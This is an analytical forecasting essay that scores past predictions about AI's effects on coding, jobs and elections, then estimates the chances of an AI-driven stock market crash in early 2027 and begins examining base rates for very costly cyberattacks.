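The share of code written by AI also overstates how much of the work it does. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person for the same function, 80% of the lines amounts to only 67% of the functions. METR (2026) lists this verbosity as one reason Anthropic's code output may exaggerate the real gain. Another is that AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that they would never have written before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If those problems are ignored, METR's models convert the growth in output to a productivity gain of roughly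 2.3 to 2.9 times.

Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes a third of the week and AI does all of it instantly, the same work takes two thirds as long, so the engineer works 1.5 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code reduces the gain and can cancel it. In a randomised trial of tools from early 2025, when Amodei made his forecast, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI.

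Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year later and decided that Amodei had been wrong only insofar as his remarks were "too facile". That verdict is fair about the direction of change but too generous about the date. A forecast of three to six months that comes true after fourteen, at one company, would have badly misled anyone who planned hiring around it. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is small for a forecast about a decade, but too large to reliably place an event within a three-month span.

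### A software engineer's whole job

Amodei made a bolder claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (date from Haider, 2026: *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*). According to the Forum's automatic speech-recognition transcript, he began the sentence with "I think, I don't know" and said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end".

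Coverage dropped most of those hedges within a day. Haider's headline said that AI "will replace" software engineers and presented "I don't write any code anymore" as though Amodei were describing himself. He was quoting engineers at Anthropic, who added that they still edit the model's code and "do the things around it". Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, wrote that Amodei believed engineers might soon be "an extinct species". Amodei had described what a model could do, but a company can automate most of a job's tasks and still keep the people who do it, for example because they take on more projects.

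The six-month deadline passed on 20 July 2026, and the twelve-month deadline is 20 January 2027, three weeks into the window of the test questions. The closest public measure of progress is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude does largely on its own, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If the share kept rising by five points a month, it would be just over half in January. The share for software engineering alone may be higher, since the measure also covers other work. So Anthropic might be able to argue by the twelve-month deadline that its models do "most" of the work. It looks very unlikely that they will do "all" of it by then, or that models will do even "most" of it at ordinary companies.

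No outcome could prove the claim wrong, because it only uses the word "might". Amodei made a larger but more exact claim at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was "70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive within two, three or "maybe four" years. If such models haven't appeared by March 2029, a 75% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.56.

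Anthropic has predicted that what it calls powerful AI, a similar level of ability, will arrive by early 2027. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave that about a 6% chance under his own definition. He credited the company for making a prediction but wanted it to be more precise and to include intermediate predictions that people could check. Those would have been useful by now because, with weeks to go, outsiders still have to guess how far Anthropic's unreleased models are from the company's description.

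### Shumer's comparison with February 2020

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published an essay that was read more than 70 million times, according to Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. In the Fortune version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were overreacting. About three weeks later, "the entire world changed". He thinks that with AI, we are at the same stage of "something much, much bigger than Covid".

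His evidence comes mostly from his own work. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves for four hours, and returns to find that it has written the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. He argues that factory workers who lost their jobs could retrain for office work, but people who lose office jobs to AI will have no similar work to move into, because AI is improving at all mental work at once.

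Shumer writes in the essay that the ability to cause massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year" but will take "some time to ripple through the economy", and that the next two to five years will be disorienting. He never claims that the world will change in three weeks, though many readers probably remembered that figure and forgot the longer timeline.

In March 2020, Covid cases outside China doubled about every four days, so they increased about 38-fold in three weeks. If AI capability doubles every four months, the same increase takes about 21 months. Counting from February 2026, that leads to November 2027, close to the early end of Shumer's own range. Taken this way, the analogy is a reasonable reminder that exponential growth looks harmless at first, but it doesn't show whether growth in AI capability will close offices.

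Pavón's main objection is that a virus spreads without anyone's permission, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement, liability rules and slow-moving organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for gradual change on the same delays. A hospital, for example, has to compare suppliers and settle who pays for a missed tumour before an AI system can read its scans. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks also accepts that capabilities are advancing fast but calls the analogy "fundamentally wrong". TBPN's *AI Is Not Covid* pointed out that healthcare and social assistance were supporting the economy, and that the latest American jobs report showed 130,000 new jobs when economists had expected 65,000.

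Shumer had already conceded part of this. He lists licensed professions and heavily regulated industries among the places where AI will arrive later, and says that such barriers "buy time". So he and Pavón disagree mainly about how long the barriers will delay AI. A single good jobs report is weak evidence for either side, because it covers a month when few companies had yet used the models that impressed Shumer.

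In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Chilson and Frazier, who work on technology policy and favour light regulation, objected more to the essay's tone than to its timing. They agree that AI can do complex tasks at record speed. But they think that opening with a deadly pandemic was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a useful technology. Shumer has since said that he didn't mean to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier's argument is about the warning's possible effects, so it isn't evidence that the warning is wrong.

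Ten months later, nothing like the spring of 2020 has happened. Between February and April of that year, American unemployment rose from 3.5% to almost 15%. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, economists still disagreed about whether AI would reduce the number of jobs at all. AI has kept improving quickly since the essay, as Shumer expected, but there is less support for his rule that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will do it almost perfectly in six months. In METR's July contest, for example, AI agents still got much less improvement for the money than human contributors did.

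The essay's prediction with the nearest deadline, about the end of 2026, can't be scored because Shumer gave no test for when AI is capable of massive disruption. His two to five years of upheaval run until early 2031. Events haven't shown that readers were foolish to build up savings because of the essay, but any who expected their offices to empty by March 2026 were wrong.

### Faked videos and the 2024 elections

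Researchers have properly studied some warnings about AI whose deadlines have passed. More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people feared that *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, would mislead voters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes a January 2024 warning from the World Economic Forum, which called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying material that "could destabilize societies".

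In that study, the most detailed check, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in that year's elections worldwide. They noted the purpose of each and estimated what it would have cost without AI. Half had no deceptive purpose, according to the summary in Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. For the 39 that did, Reason reports that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

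The best-known American case shows why the low cost of AI fakes mattered so little. In January 2024 voters received a phone call with a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The New Orleans magician who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who hired him then faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI had cut the cost of the recording from perhaps a few hundred dollars to one, but the consultant risked a fine thousands of times larger than either amount.

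*Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports this explanation with evidence about the people who make such content. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because hidden deception could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. The study presents this as an alternative to a view it attributes partly to Kapoor and Narayanan, that quality, cost and distribution limit the use of fakes. It also found harmful uses of AI in propaganda beyond deceptive images of people, which a count of deepfakes would miss.

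The false stories that spread most widely before the American vote didn't depend on AI either. PolitiFact cites the security expert Bruce Schneier on two of them, the invented claim that immigrants were eating pets and falsehoods about hurricane relief. Schneier thinks people share political material largely to signal which side they are on, in which case a crude meme can work as well as a perfect fake.

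This evidence has limits. WIRED could record only the uses that someone detected, so its list would miss any fake that fooled everybody. The list also doesn't measure how many votes the fakes changed. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse", so they had a reason to welcome what they found. A researcher quoted by PolitiFact thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Still, a warning that fakes would upset elections in 2024 implied a visible effect, and nobody has shown that a fake decided a national result that year. The warning was wrong for 2024, though better fakes or weaker enforcement could make a later one right.

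### How AI 2027 has kept to its schedule

The AI 2027 scenario, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, is unusual because they included many dated figures and later graded themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of events against the scenario's schedule. A pace of 1 means events arrive on schedule, and 0.5 means they take twice as long. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65. At that pace, an event the scenario placed twelve months after publication would take a little over eighteen.

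The average covers very different results. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI has to fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

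The 65% also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged across categories. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power and would dominate a simple average, so the authors, to their credit, preferred the lower figure even though it made them look worse.

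They later revised the 2025 result to "more like 75%", and a 2026 update put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the 2026 increase may not reflect faster progress, because the update left out old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even at 75% of the pace, events that the scenario places in January 2027 would come around August. Anyone using AI 2027 as a timetable should therefore expect its early-2027 events to come after the first quarter of that year. The delay would matter little to someone preparing for the decade as a whole.

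Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of change. In a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted only about half the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doubts that overestimating that year's progress should lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much.

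An older forecast was too slow by a wider margin. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast almost entirely right, though the post's author helped write AI 2027 and so is hardly neutral. The post also admits that the rise in AI-generated propaganda Kokotajlo predicted didn't happen.

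### Do claims about capability do better?

These cases suggest that people predict what AI can do more accurately than how it will affect society. A plausible reason is that researchers can extend a curve of test scores, while effects on society also depend on laws, habits and how people respond. This pattern still needs to be checked by counting how many claims were right, and eight of them are definite enough to score, at least roughly.

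| Claim | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Capability | Roughly true at Anthropic, eight months late |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Capability | No, 74.5% |
| AI completes coding tasks of the length that AI 2027 expected by the end of 2025 | Capability | Roughly, depending on which version of the forecast counts |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy in 2025 | Capability | Yes, about three years early |
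| Deepfakes upset elections in 2024 | Effect | No |
| AI-generated propaganda rises in the early 2020s | Effect | No |
| The public comes to see AI as a leading issue, as in AI 2027 | Effect | No, on the survey that its authors chose |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Effect | Yes, about $20 billion |

With generous scoring, three of the four claims about capabilities were about right, compared with one of the four about effects. If the four successes were spread at random among the eight claims, at least three would be capability claims 24% of the time. Judged strictly by its wording and deadline, the claim about code was wrong. That leaves three successes, two of them capability claims, and a random spread would give capability claims at least two of the three 50% of the time. The results are consistent with capability claims being more accurate than claims about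 effects, but they barely support it.

The eight claims aren't independent either. Six come from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and two of the three failures about effects concern propaganda. The exception, revenue, also weakens the pattern, because it depends on millions of people and companies deciding to pay for AI. An AI 2027 co-author said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. If revenue is a reasonable measure of adoption, AI has been adopted faster than even some of the most aggressive forecasters expected, although companies can pay for a tool long before it changes how they work.

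Being late also hurts forecasts about effects more than forecasts about capabilities. The forecast about code gets partial credit because a share of 80% is close to 90%. A forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment gets no credit until that happens, even if pressure on jobs is building. If effects follow capabilities after a delay, claims about effects will always look worse when scored early, and some that count as failures today will turn out to have been wrong only about timing.

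The deadlines for Amodei's Davos claim, Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI and Shumer's end-of-year remark will all pass by the spring. They won't help much in judging warnings of disruption, because all three are about what AI can do. The four test questions are about its effects, and each answer will add one more case to the record.

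## How soon AI could set off a market crash

The markets question requires a fall of at least 20% from the last close of 2026, on any trading day up to 31 March. Falls that fast are rare, happening about once every eight years. Since the S&P 500 took its present form in March 1957, it has lost 20% or more within three months in nine episodes, measured by daily closing prices: in 1962, 1970, 1974, 1987, 2001, 2002, 2008–09, 2020 and 2022.

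The question is stricter than that count because it measures the fall from a fixed date. In eight of the 278 full calendar quarters up to September 2026, the index closed at least 20% below its level at the end of the previous quarter, a base rate of 2.9% per quarter.

| Quarter | Largest fall from the previous quarter's close | Distance below the record at the start | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
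| April–June 1962 | 25% | 4% | High share prices, President Kennedy's dispute with steel companies |
| April–June 1970 | 23% | 17% | Tight credit and a recession |
| July–September 1974 | 26% | 28% | Oil shock and inflation |
| October–December 1987 | 30% | 4% | Black Monday, made worse by automatic selling |
| July–September 2001 | 21% | 20% | End of the internet boom, 11 September attacks |
| October–December 2008 | 35% | 25% | Banking crisis |
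| January–March 2009 | 25% | 42% | Banking crisis |
| January–March 2020 | 31% | under 1% | Covid-19 |

The index fell between 19% and 20% in three more quarters, in 2002, 2018 and 2022, so lowering the threshold by one percentage point would raise the base rate to 4%. The base rate also depends on how far the index starts below its record. Five of the eight quarters began with the index already 17% or more below its record, but in early December 2026 it was only about 5% below. Roughly half of all quarters have begun that close to a record, and the base rate for those quarters is about 2%.

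The collapse of internet shares is the closest precedent for an AI bust, and it was slow. The S&P 500 lost 49% between March 2000 and October 2002. But it fell 20% from the previous quarter's close in only one of the eleven quarters from April 2000 to December 2002, and that quarter included the attacks of 11 September. On this precedent, even someone sure that an AI bust had begun should give any particular quarter only about a 9% chance of such a fall.

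### Opposite triggers

AI could bring share prices down by disappointing investors or by succeeding. If revenue from AI falls short, companies will write down the value of their data centres and order fewer chips, which hurts chip suppliers. If AI works very well, it can take business from companies that sell software, process payments or manage money, and their shares fall.

The index is much more exposed to disappointment about AI than to its success, because it weights companies by market value and AI firms are now among the largest. Suppose AI firms and their suppliers make up 40% of the index. If they lose half their value and nothing else changes, the index falls by 20%. If AI succeeds, their shares will probably rise. If they gain 20%, the other 60% of the index would have to lose almost 47% of its value for the index to fall as far. Success could still cause losses that large if,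 for example, job losses cut consumer spending severely, but that would probably take longer than a quarter.

A sell-off in January 2025 had elements of both triggers. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer expensive chips, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The news was good for most businesses that use AI, because AI had become cheaper without becoming worse.

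The S&P 500 fell only 1.5% that day, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose. Nvidia gained almost 9% the next day, and the S&P 500 set a record on 19 February. R1 had been public for a week before the sell-off, so its release date would have been a poor guide to when the market would fall.

The other famous episode began over a weekend in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It imagines a world in which AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce, consumer spending collapses, and the S&P 500 falls to 38% below its October 2026 high. On Monday 23 February, the Dow lost more than 800 points, which was less than 2%. In *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, DePorre (2026) called the essay the main reason for the fall, although Citrini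 had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

There were other reasons to sell that day. Anthropic announced that its coding tool could cut the time needed to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, from years to quarters. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that shares in IBM, which earns a lot from such work, fell 13%, their worst day since 2000. Small adds that uncertainty about trade policy played a role. But the pattern of losses fits fear of AI better than fear of tariffs. News about tariffs should have hurt retailers, which import much of what they sell, yet DePorre lists them among the day's safe havens. American Express, DoorDash and the investment firm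 Blackstone, whose businesses the essay had described as vulnerable to AI, each lost more than 8%.

The damage to the wider market did not last. In the months that followed, the S&P 500 never fell as much as 10% below its record, and on 6 October it set a new one, about 14% above its level at the start of the year. It then fell sharply because investors had begun to doubt that AI would earn enough. Citrini's essay had also imagined an October peak, but the cause it gave for the fall was almost the reverse.

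### The fall of November 2026

By 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October record, which investors call a correction. Nvidia fell 13.8% that day, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Anthropic, which had started trading the day before in the largest public offering ever, fell 9.1%. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) puts the week's fall at 8.6% for the S&P 500 and 10% for the Nasdaq, which has a larger share of technology companies.

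Investors had several worries at once. They thought AI companies were spending too much, and candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction had just won seats in the midterm elections. The American market regulator was examining Nvidia's accounts, and Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lost his job because of a scandal. The S&P 500 rose nearly 5% on Monday 23 November, when he got his job back. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026) shows that the index stood at 7,401 on 2 December, up 8.1% for the year.

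At its lowest, Nvidia had lost nearly half its value since October, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*, while the S&P 500 had lost only a little over 11%. Even on 20 November, most shares outside technology rose. A 20% fall in the S&P 500 would therefore need either a much wider collapse among AI companies or losses that spread to the rest of the market.

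The quick recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because President Trump could call for Huang's return but can't order customers to pay more for AI. Shares do look cheaper than they did. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) puts the S&P 500 at about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023. But that helps only if companies earn what analysts expect, and much of the expected growth comes from AI spending. If analysts cut their earnings forecasts by 20% and investors still paid 17 times expected earnings, the index would also fall by 20%.

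The estimated chance that a correction will become a bear market depends on which past corrections one counts. Five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983 became bear markets, a strategist told CBS News in *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026), which suggests a one-in-three chance. Head Topics' *Fed December Rate Hike Odds Rise as S&P 500 Faces Worst Week* reports that since 1950, all eight corrections that began after inflation had risen by at least a percentage point in a year became bear markets. Only three corrections have come while investors expected further interest-rate rises, as they do now, and two of those became bear markets.

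None of these counts has a ninety-day limit, and all of them measure from the peak. If the S&P 500 ends 2026 near 7,400, it would enter a bear market at about 6,250, but the test question requires a close of 5,920 or lower, which is 24% below the October record.

### How circular financing could lead to defaults

One of the worries in November was *circular financing*, in which AI firms invest in, lend to and buy from one another. To see why this is fragile, suppose a chip-maker invests $6 billion a year in an AI developer. The developer earns another $4 billion from its own customers and spends the whole $10 billion renting computing power from a data-centre company. That company buys its chips from the chip-maker with borrowed money and must pay its lenders $7 billion a year.

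While investors are confident, everyone gets paid. Much of the chip-maker's investment comes back to it as orders, its sales grow, and its rising share price makes the next investment easier. A loss of confidence could undo this in five steps:

1. Investors start to doubt that AI will earn enough. The chip-maker's shares fall, and it stops investing in the developer.
2. The developer now has only the $4 billion from its customers, so it pays the data-centre company $4 billion instead of $10 billion.
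3. The data-centre company can't pay the $7 billion it owes. It defaults unless its lenders give it more time.
4. Lenders to similar companies fear a run, so they refuse to renew their loans or demand higher interest. Those companies cancel chip orders, so the chip-maker loses sales while its stake in the developer also loses value.
5. Lenders who have made losses sell other assets to raise cash, which pushes down prices outside the AI industry.

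The developer's customers spent the same $4 billion throughout. The defaults came from the withdrawal of money that had never depended on customers.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said on 16 November 2026 that circular financing had reached slightly more than $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt. "It's not a huge size, but it is a rapid increase," she said, according to Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026). The companies in the S&P 500 are worth roughly $60 trillion, so a 20% fall would erase about $12 trillion, far more than losses on these deals alone could explain. Investors would also have to lower their estimates of what AI companies will earn, and circular deals make those estimates harder to check. Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, notes that the deals obscure how much demand comes from real customers.

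The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described a similar chain of events in December. It warned that if AI is slow to pay off, a sharp fall in prices could make refinancing difficult and then lead to defaults, with losses for indebted investors, private lenders and banks. Lenders already show small signs of concern. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, the OECD noted that insurance against default by large American AI companies had become more expensive relative to insurance for other borrowers with good credit ratings.

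Loans come due on fixed dates and tenants take months to break a contract, so defaults would probably come well after share prices fall. For the first quarter of 2027, circular financing matters mostly because it could make investors sell before any company misses a payment.

### What the IMF, the OECD and the Federal Reserve have said

All three institutions have described an AI-led crash, but none has given it a probability. Georgieva said in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg", AI, and that a wobble could cause financial trouble. She also called recent market swings orderly and unlikely to cause wider disruption. Four days later the S&P 500 finished its worst week since April 2025, but the market has since rebounded, so her judgement has held up so far.

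In October she had warned of a "period of maximum risk" between the building boom and the arrival of AI's benefits, according to Mint's *'Love it, hate it, or fear it’*. Nobody knows when those benefits will arrive, so this period could come next spring or several years from now. UA.News' *IMF chief Georgieva warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks* describes an adverse scenario that the IMF had published earlier, in which American shares could lose 20% in 2026 and world output in 2028 would be 1.1% below the IMF's main forecast. The S&P 500 was up 8% for the year in early December, and little time remained for the 2026 fall in shares to happen.

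The OECD's downside scenario, from its outlook of 4 December 2026, combines a slump in share prices with more expensive borrowing and high energy prices. Together these would cut global growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). Growth in 2027 would be about 2.6%, compared with 3.3% in the main forecast. Part of the reduction comes from expensive oil and gas, which have little to do with AI, though some coverage attributed the whole reduction to an AI crash.

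NDTV Profit's *OECD Nudges Up 2026 Global Growth To 2.9% On AI Surge* (2026) reports that in September the OECD had also put the cost of several risks, including extreme weather and disappointing returns on AI, at 0.7 points. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, called the December scenario "pretty doom and gloom" but said that an AI-driven crash was not a prediction for the next year, according to Common Dreams, a campaigning news site citing his Guardian interview.

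On 16 November, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh set out three scenarios for AI, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*. In the most favourable, AI raises productivity, and workers and investors share the gains. In another, output rises but many people lose their jobs. In the third, returns on AI disappoint after heavy investment and large rises in share prices. AP reports Warsh as saying that "equity valuations could fall, leading to an economic slowdown", with a more noticeable rise in unemployment. Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reports that he stressed his staff's scenarios were illustrations, not predictions.

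These statements are better evidence about how a crash could happen than about when. They also matter for the second half of the test question, because officials who have already explained publicly how AI could cause a crash will find it easier to name AI as the cause if one happens.

### What option prices implied

Option prices give a rough probability of a large market move. An option lets its owner buy or sell at a fixed price, so it costs more when traders expect large moves. The exchange company Cboe uses the prices of S&P 500 options to calculate the VIX, which is the size of moves traders expect over the next 30 days, stated as an annual percentage. Typical moves grow with the square root of time, so the typical move over three months is half the annual figure.

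With the VIX at 19, a typical three-month move is 9.5%. A 20% fall, which is 0.223 in natural logarithms, is about 2.3 times that size. If price changes followed a normal distribution, the index would have about a 1% chance of ending the quarter that low. The chance of it closing that low on at least one day is about twice as high, because an index that has fallen that far is about as likely to end the quarter above that level as below it.

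| Date in 2026 | VIX | Typical three-month move | Rough chance of a 20% fall at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November (high) | 40 | 20% | 26% |
| 25 November | 27 | 13.5% | 10% |
| 1 December | 19 | 9.5% | 2% |

The November readings come from Ahmed's *Buy the stock dip?*, and the last reading, just above 19, comes from EconoTimes' *VIX Ends Just Above 19 as Traders Buy Major U.S. ETF Calls* (2026). The table exaggerates the danger on 20 and 25 November, because traders then expected the next few weeks to be rougher than the months after. But expectations did change quickly. On Kalshi, a prediction market, the chance that the S&P 500 would pass 8,000 in 2026 fell from 72% on 13 October to 6% on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). An estimate made in early December could easily be out of date by New Year's Eve.

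The 2% could be too low because large falls happen more often than a normal distribution implies. In 1987 the S&P 500 lost 20% in one day, which would be practically impossible under that distribution. The 2% could also be too high because people pay more for protection than it is worth on average, as they do for home insurance, so option prices tend to imply bigger moves than the market actually makes.

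Some professionals also distrusted the calm. In Traders Magazine's *VOL REPORT* (2026), Cboe's analysts attributed the VIX's 12-point drop in the last week of November largely to the rally in shares. They thought options traders didn't believe in the rebound. One fund manager told Ahmed that a VIX of 30 usually means shares are near their lowest point, but that "the consequences of being wrong are pretty severe here".

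### An estimate for January to March 2027

The chance of the fall depends mainly on whether an AI bust is under way. If it is, the internet precedent suggests about 9% for the quarter. If it isn't, the rate for quarters that begin near a record is about 2%. November's losses, the amount of borrowing and the prospect of higher interest rates make a bust plausible, while the recovery and the lower share valuations count against it. One chance in four seems reasonable:

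0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 2% = 3.75%, or about 4%

This estimate is somewhat above both the long-run base rate of 2.9% and the rough figure from option prices. A reasonable range is 2% to 6%. A forecaster would have to think a bust is more likely than not under way to defend 6%. The 9% figure also rests on a single historical case.

If the market fell 20% in early 2027, there is probably about a 75% chance that the fall would centre on AI shares, because they led the market up in 2026 and down in November. Otherwise, the fall could come from the war with Iran, oil prices or interest rates. Even if AI shares led the fall, officials might blame something else, such as high interest rates or the borrowing that magnified the losses. But the IMF, the BIS and the Federal Reserve publish regular reports on financial stability, so they will have several chances to name a cause before the end of 2027. There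 is perhaps an 80% chance that at least one of them would call AI a main cause in that case. Multiplying 75% by 80% gives a 60% chance that a 20% fall would centre on AI shares and that at least one of these institutions would call AI a main cause, with a plausible range of 45% to 75%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 closes at least 20% down | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| One of the three bodies names AI as a main cause, if it does | 45% | 60% | 75% |
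| The question resolves "yes" | 0.9% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The central figures also imply a 1.6% chance of a crash that officials attribute to other causes. If the VIX is back at 30 on the last trading day of December, the same rough calculation from option prices would give about a 14% chance of the market fall alone, whatever its cause, and the central estimate should be higher.

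## How soon AI could cause a major cyberattack or a crisis between states

The base rate for the cyberattack question, which requires more than $15 billion of damage, depends heavily on whose damage estimates a forecaster believes. There is no record of cyberattack losses comparable to the S&P 500's price history, which anyone can check for falls of 20%, because victims are spread over many countries, rarely publish their losses and can't easily separate them from those of an ordinary bad month.

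### How many attacks have cost more than $15 billion

The usual examples of very costly cyberattacks are Mydoom, Klez and Sobig, three worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) that spread by email in the early 2000s. Sentinel, a group that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, published several forecasts about cyberattacks in April 2026, and its forecasters cited these worms as past attacks that reached $15 billion in damage (Sempere, 2026, *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates*).

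Many of the largest damage figures for these worms come from mi2g, a London security firm whose estimates changed quickly. On 26 August 2003 it put the damage from Sobig at about $5.6 billion (Redmond Channel Partner, *Sobig Damage Estimated at $5.59 Billion*, 2003). A week later its figure was $29.7 billion (Gaudin, *Virus Damage Worst on Record for August*, 2003). Vmyths' *Virus Hysteria Alert* (2004) dismissed mi2g's early figure of $38.5 billion for Mydoom as "completely absurd". Later that month the firm's estimate was about twice as high (Redmond Channel Partner, *NetSky.C Variant Pushes NetSky Family Up Malware Damage List*, 2004), but a list quoted in June gave only $22.6 billion (Donelan, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*).

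| Worm | mi2g's estimates | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Klez | $13.9 billion (August 2003), $19.8 billion (quoted June 2004) | |
| Sobig | $5.6 billion (26 August 2003), $29.7 billion (2 September 2003), $37.1 billion (quoted June 2004) | $0.5 billion to $30 billion, at a congressional hearing |
| Mydoom | $38.5 billion (2 February 2004), $69.7–85.2 billion (26 February 2004), $22.6 billion (quoted June 2004) | About $4 billion, from the firm Computer Economics |

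The total cost of a past attack can't fall by two thirds, so the last Mydoom figure may cover fewer versions of the worm. iTnews' *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage* reports the much lower figure from Computer Economics. The Register's *Counting the cost of cybergeddon* printed a letter in which mi2g defended its work, but outsiders could not check the firm's model.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) tested the figures indirectly in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They note that mi2g's data imply a 46-fold rise in damage from major attacks between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations that the FBI helped to run found that losses rose by a factor of 1.6 over the same years. If the 1999 figure is right and losses grew as the survey found, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion in total, not $120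 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. Dividing the estimates by ten would put all three worms well below $15 billion.

Damage estimates for NotPetya, the 2017 attack behind the threshold in the test question, rest on better evidence but still vary widely. The White House never published the calculation behind its $10 billion estimate. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explains its method, by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion at their customers, or about $12.4 billion in total in 2026 dollars. Adding other missing victims and Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections, raises the total to roughly $17 billion, above the $15 billion threshold. But some of the lost sales must have gone to competitors,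 so the net cost to the economy was lower. A cruder method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of his own country's losses, gives only $2.6 billion, just over a sixth of the threshold.

The fullest list of expensive attacks has these problems too. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) lists 24 attacks since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims. NotPetya ranks tenth. He acknowledges that many of his sources are popular articles listing the worst viruses ever. For ten of the attacks, he found either a single estimate or several identical ones that may share a source. One estimate for NotPetya, $8 billion, came from an offhand remark he had made himself at an insurance workshop.

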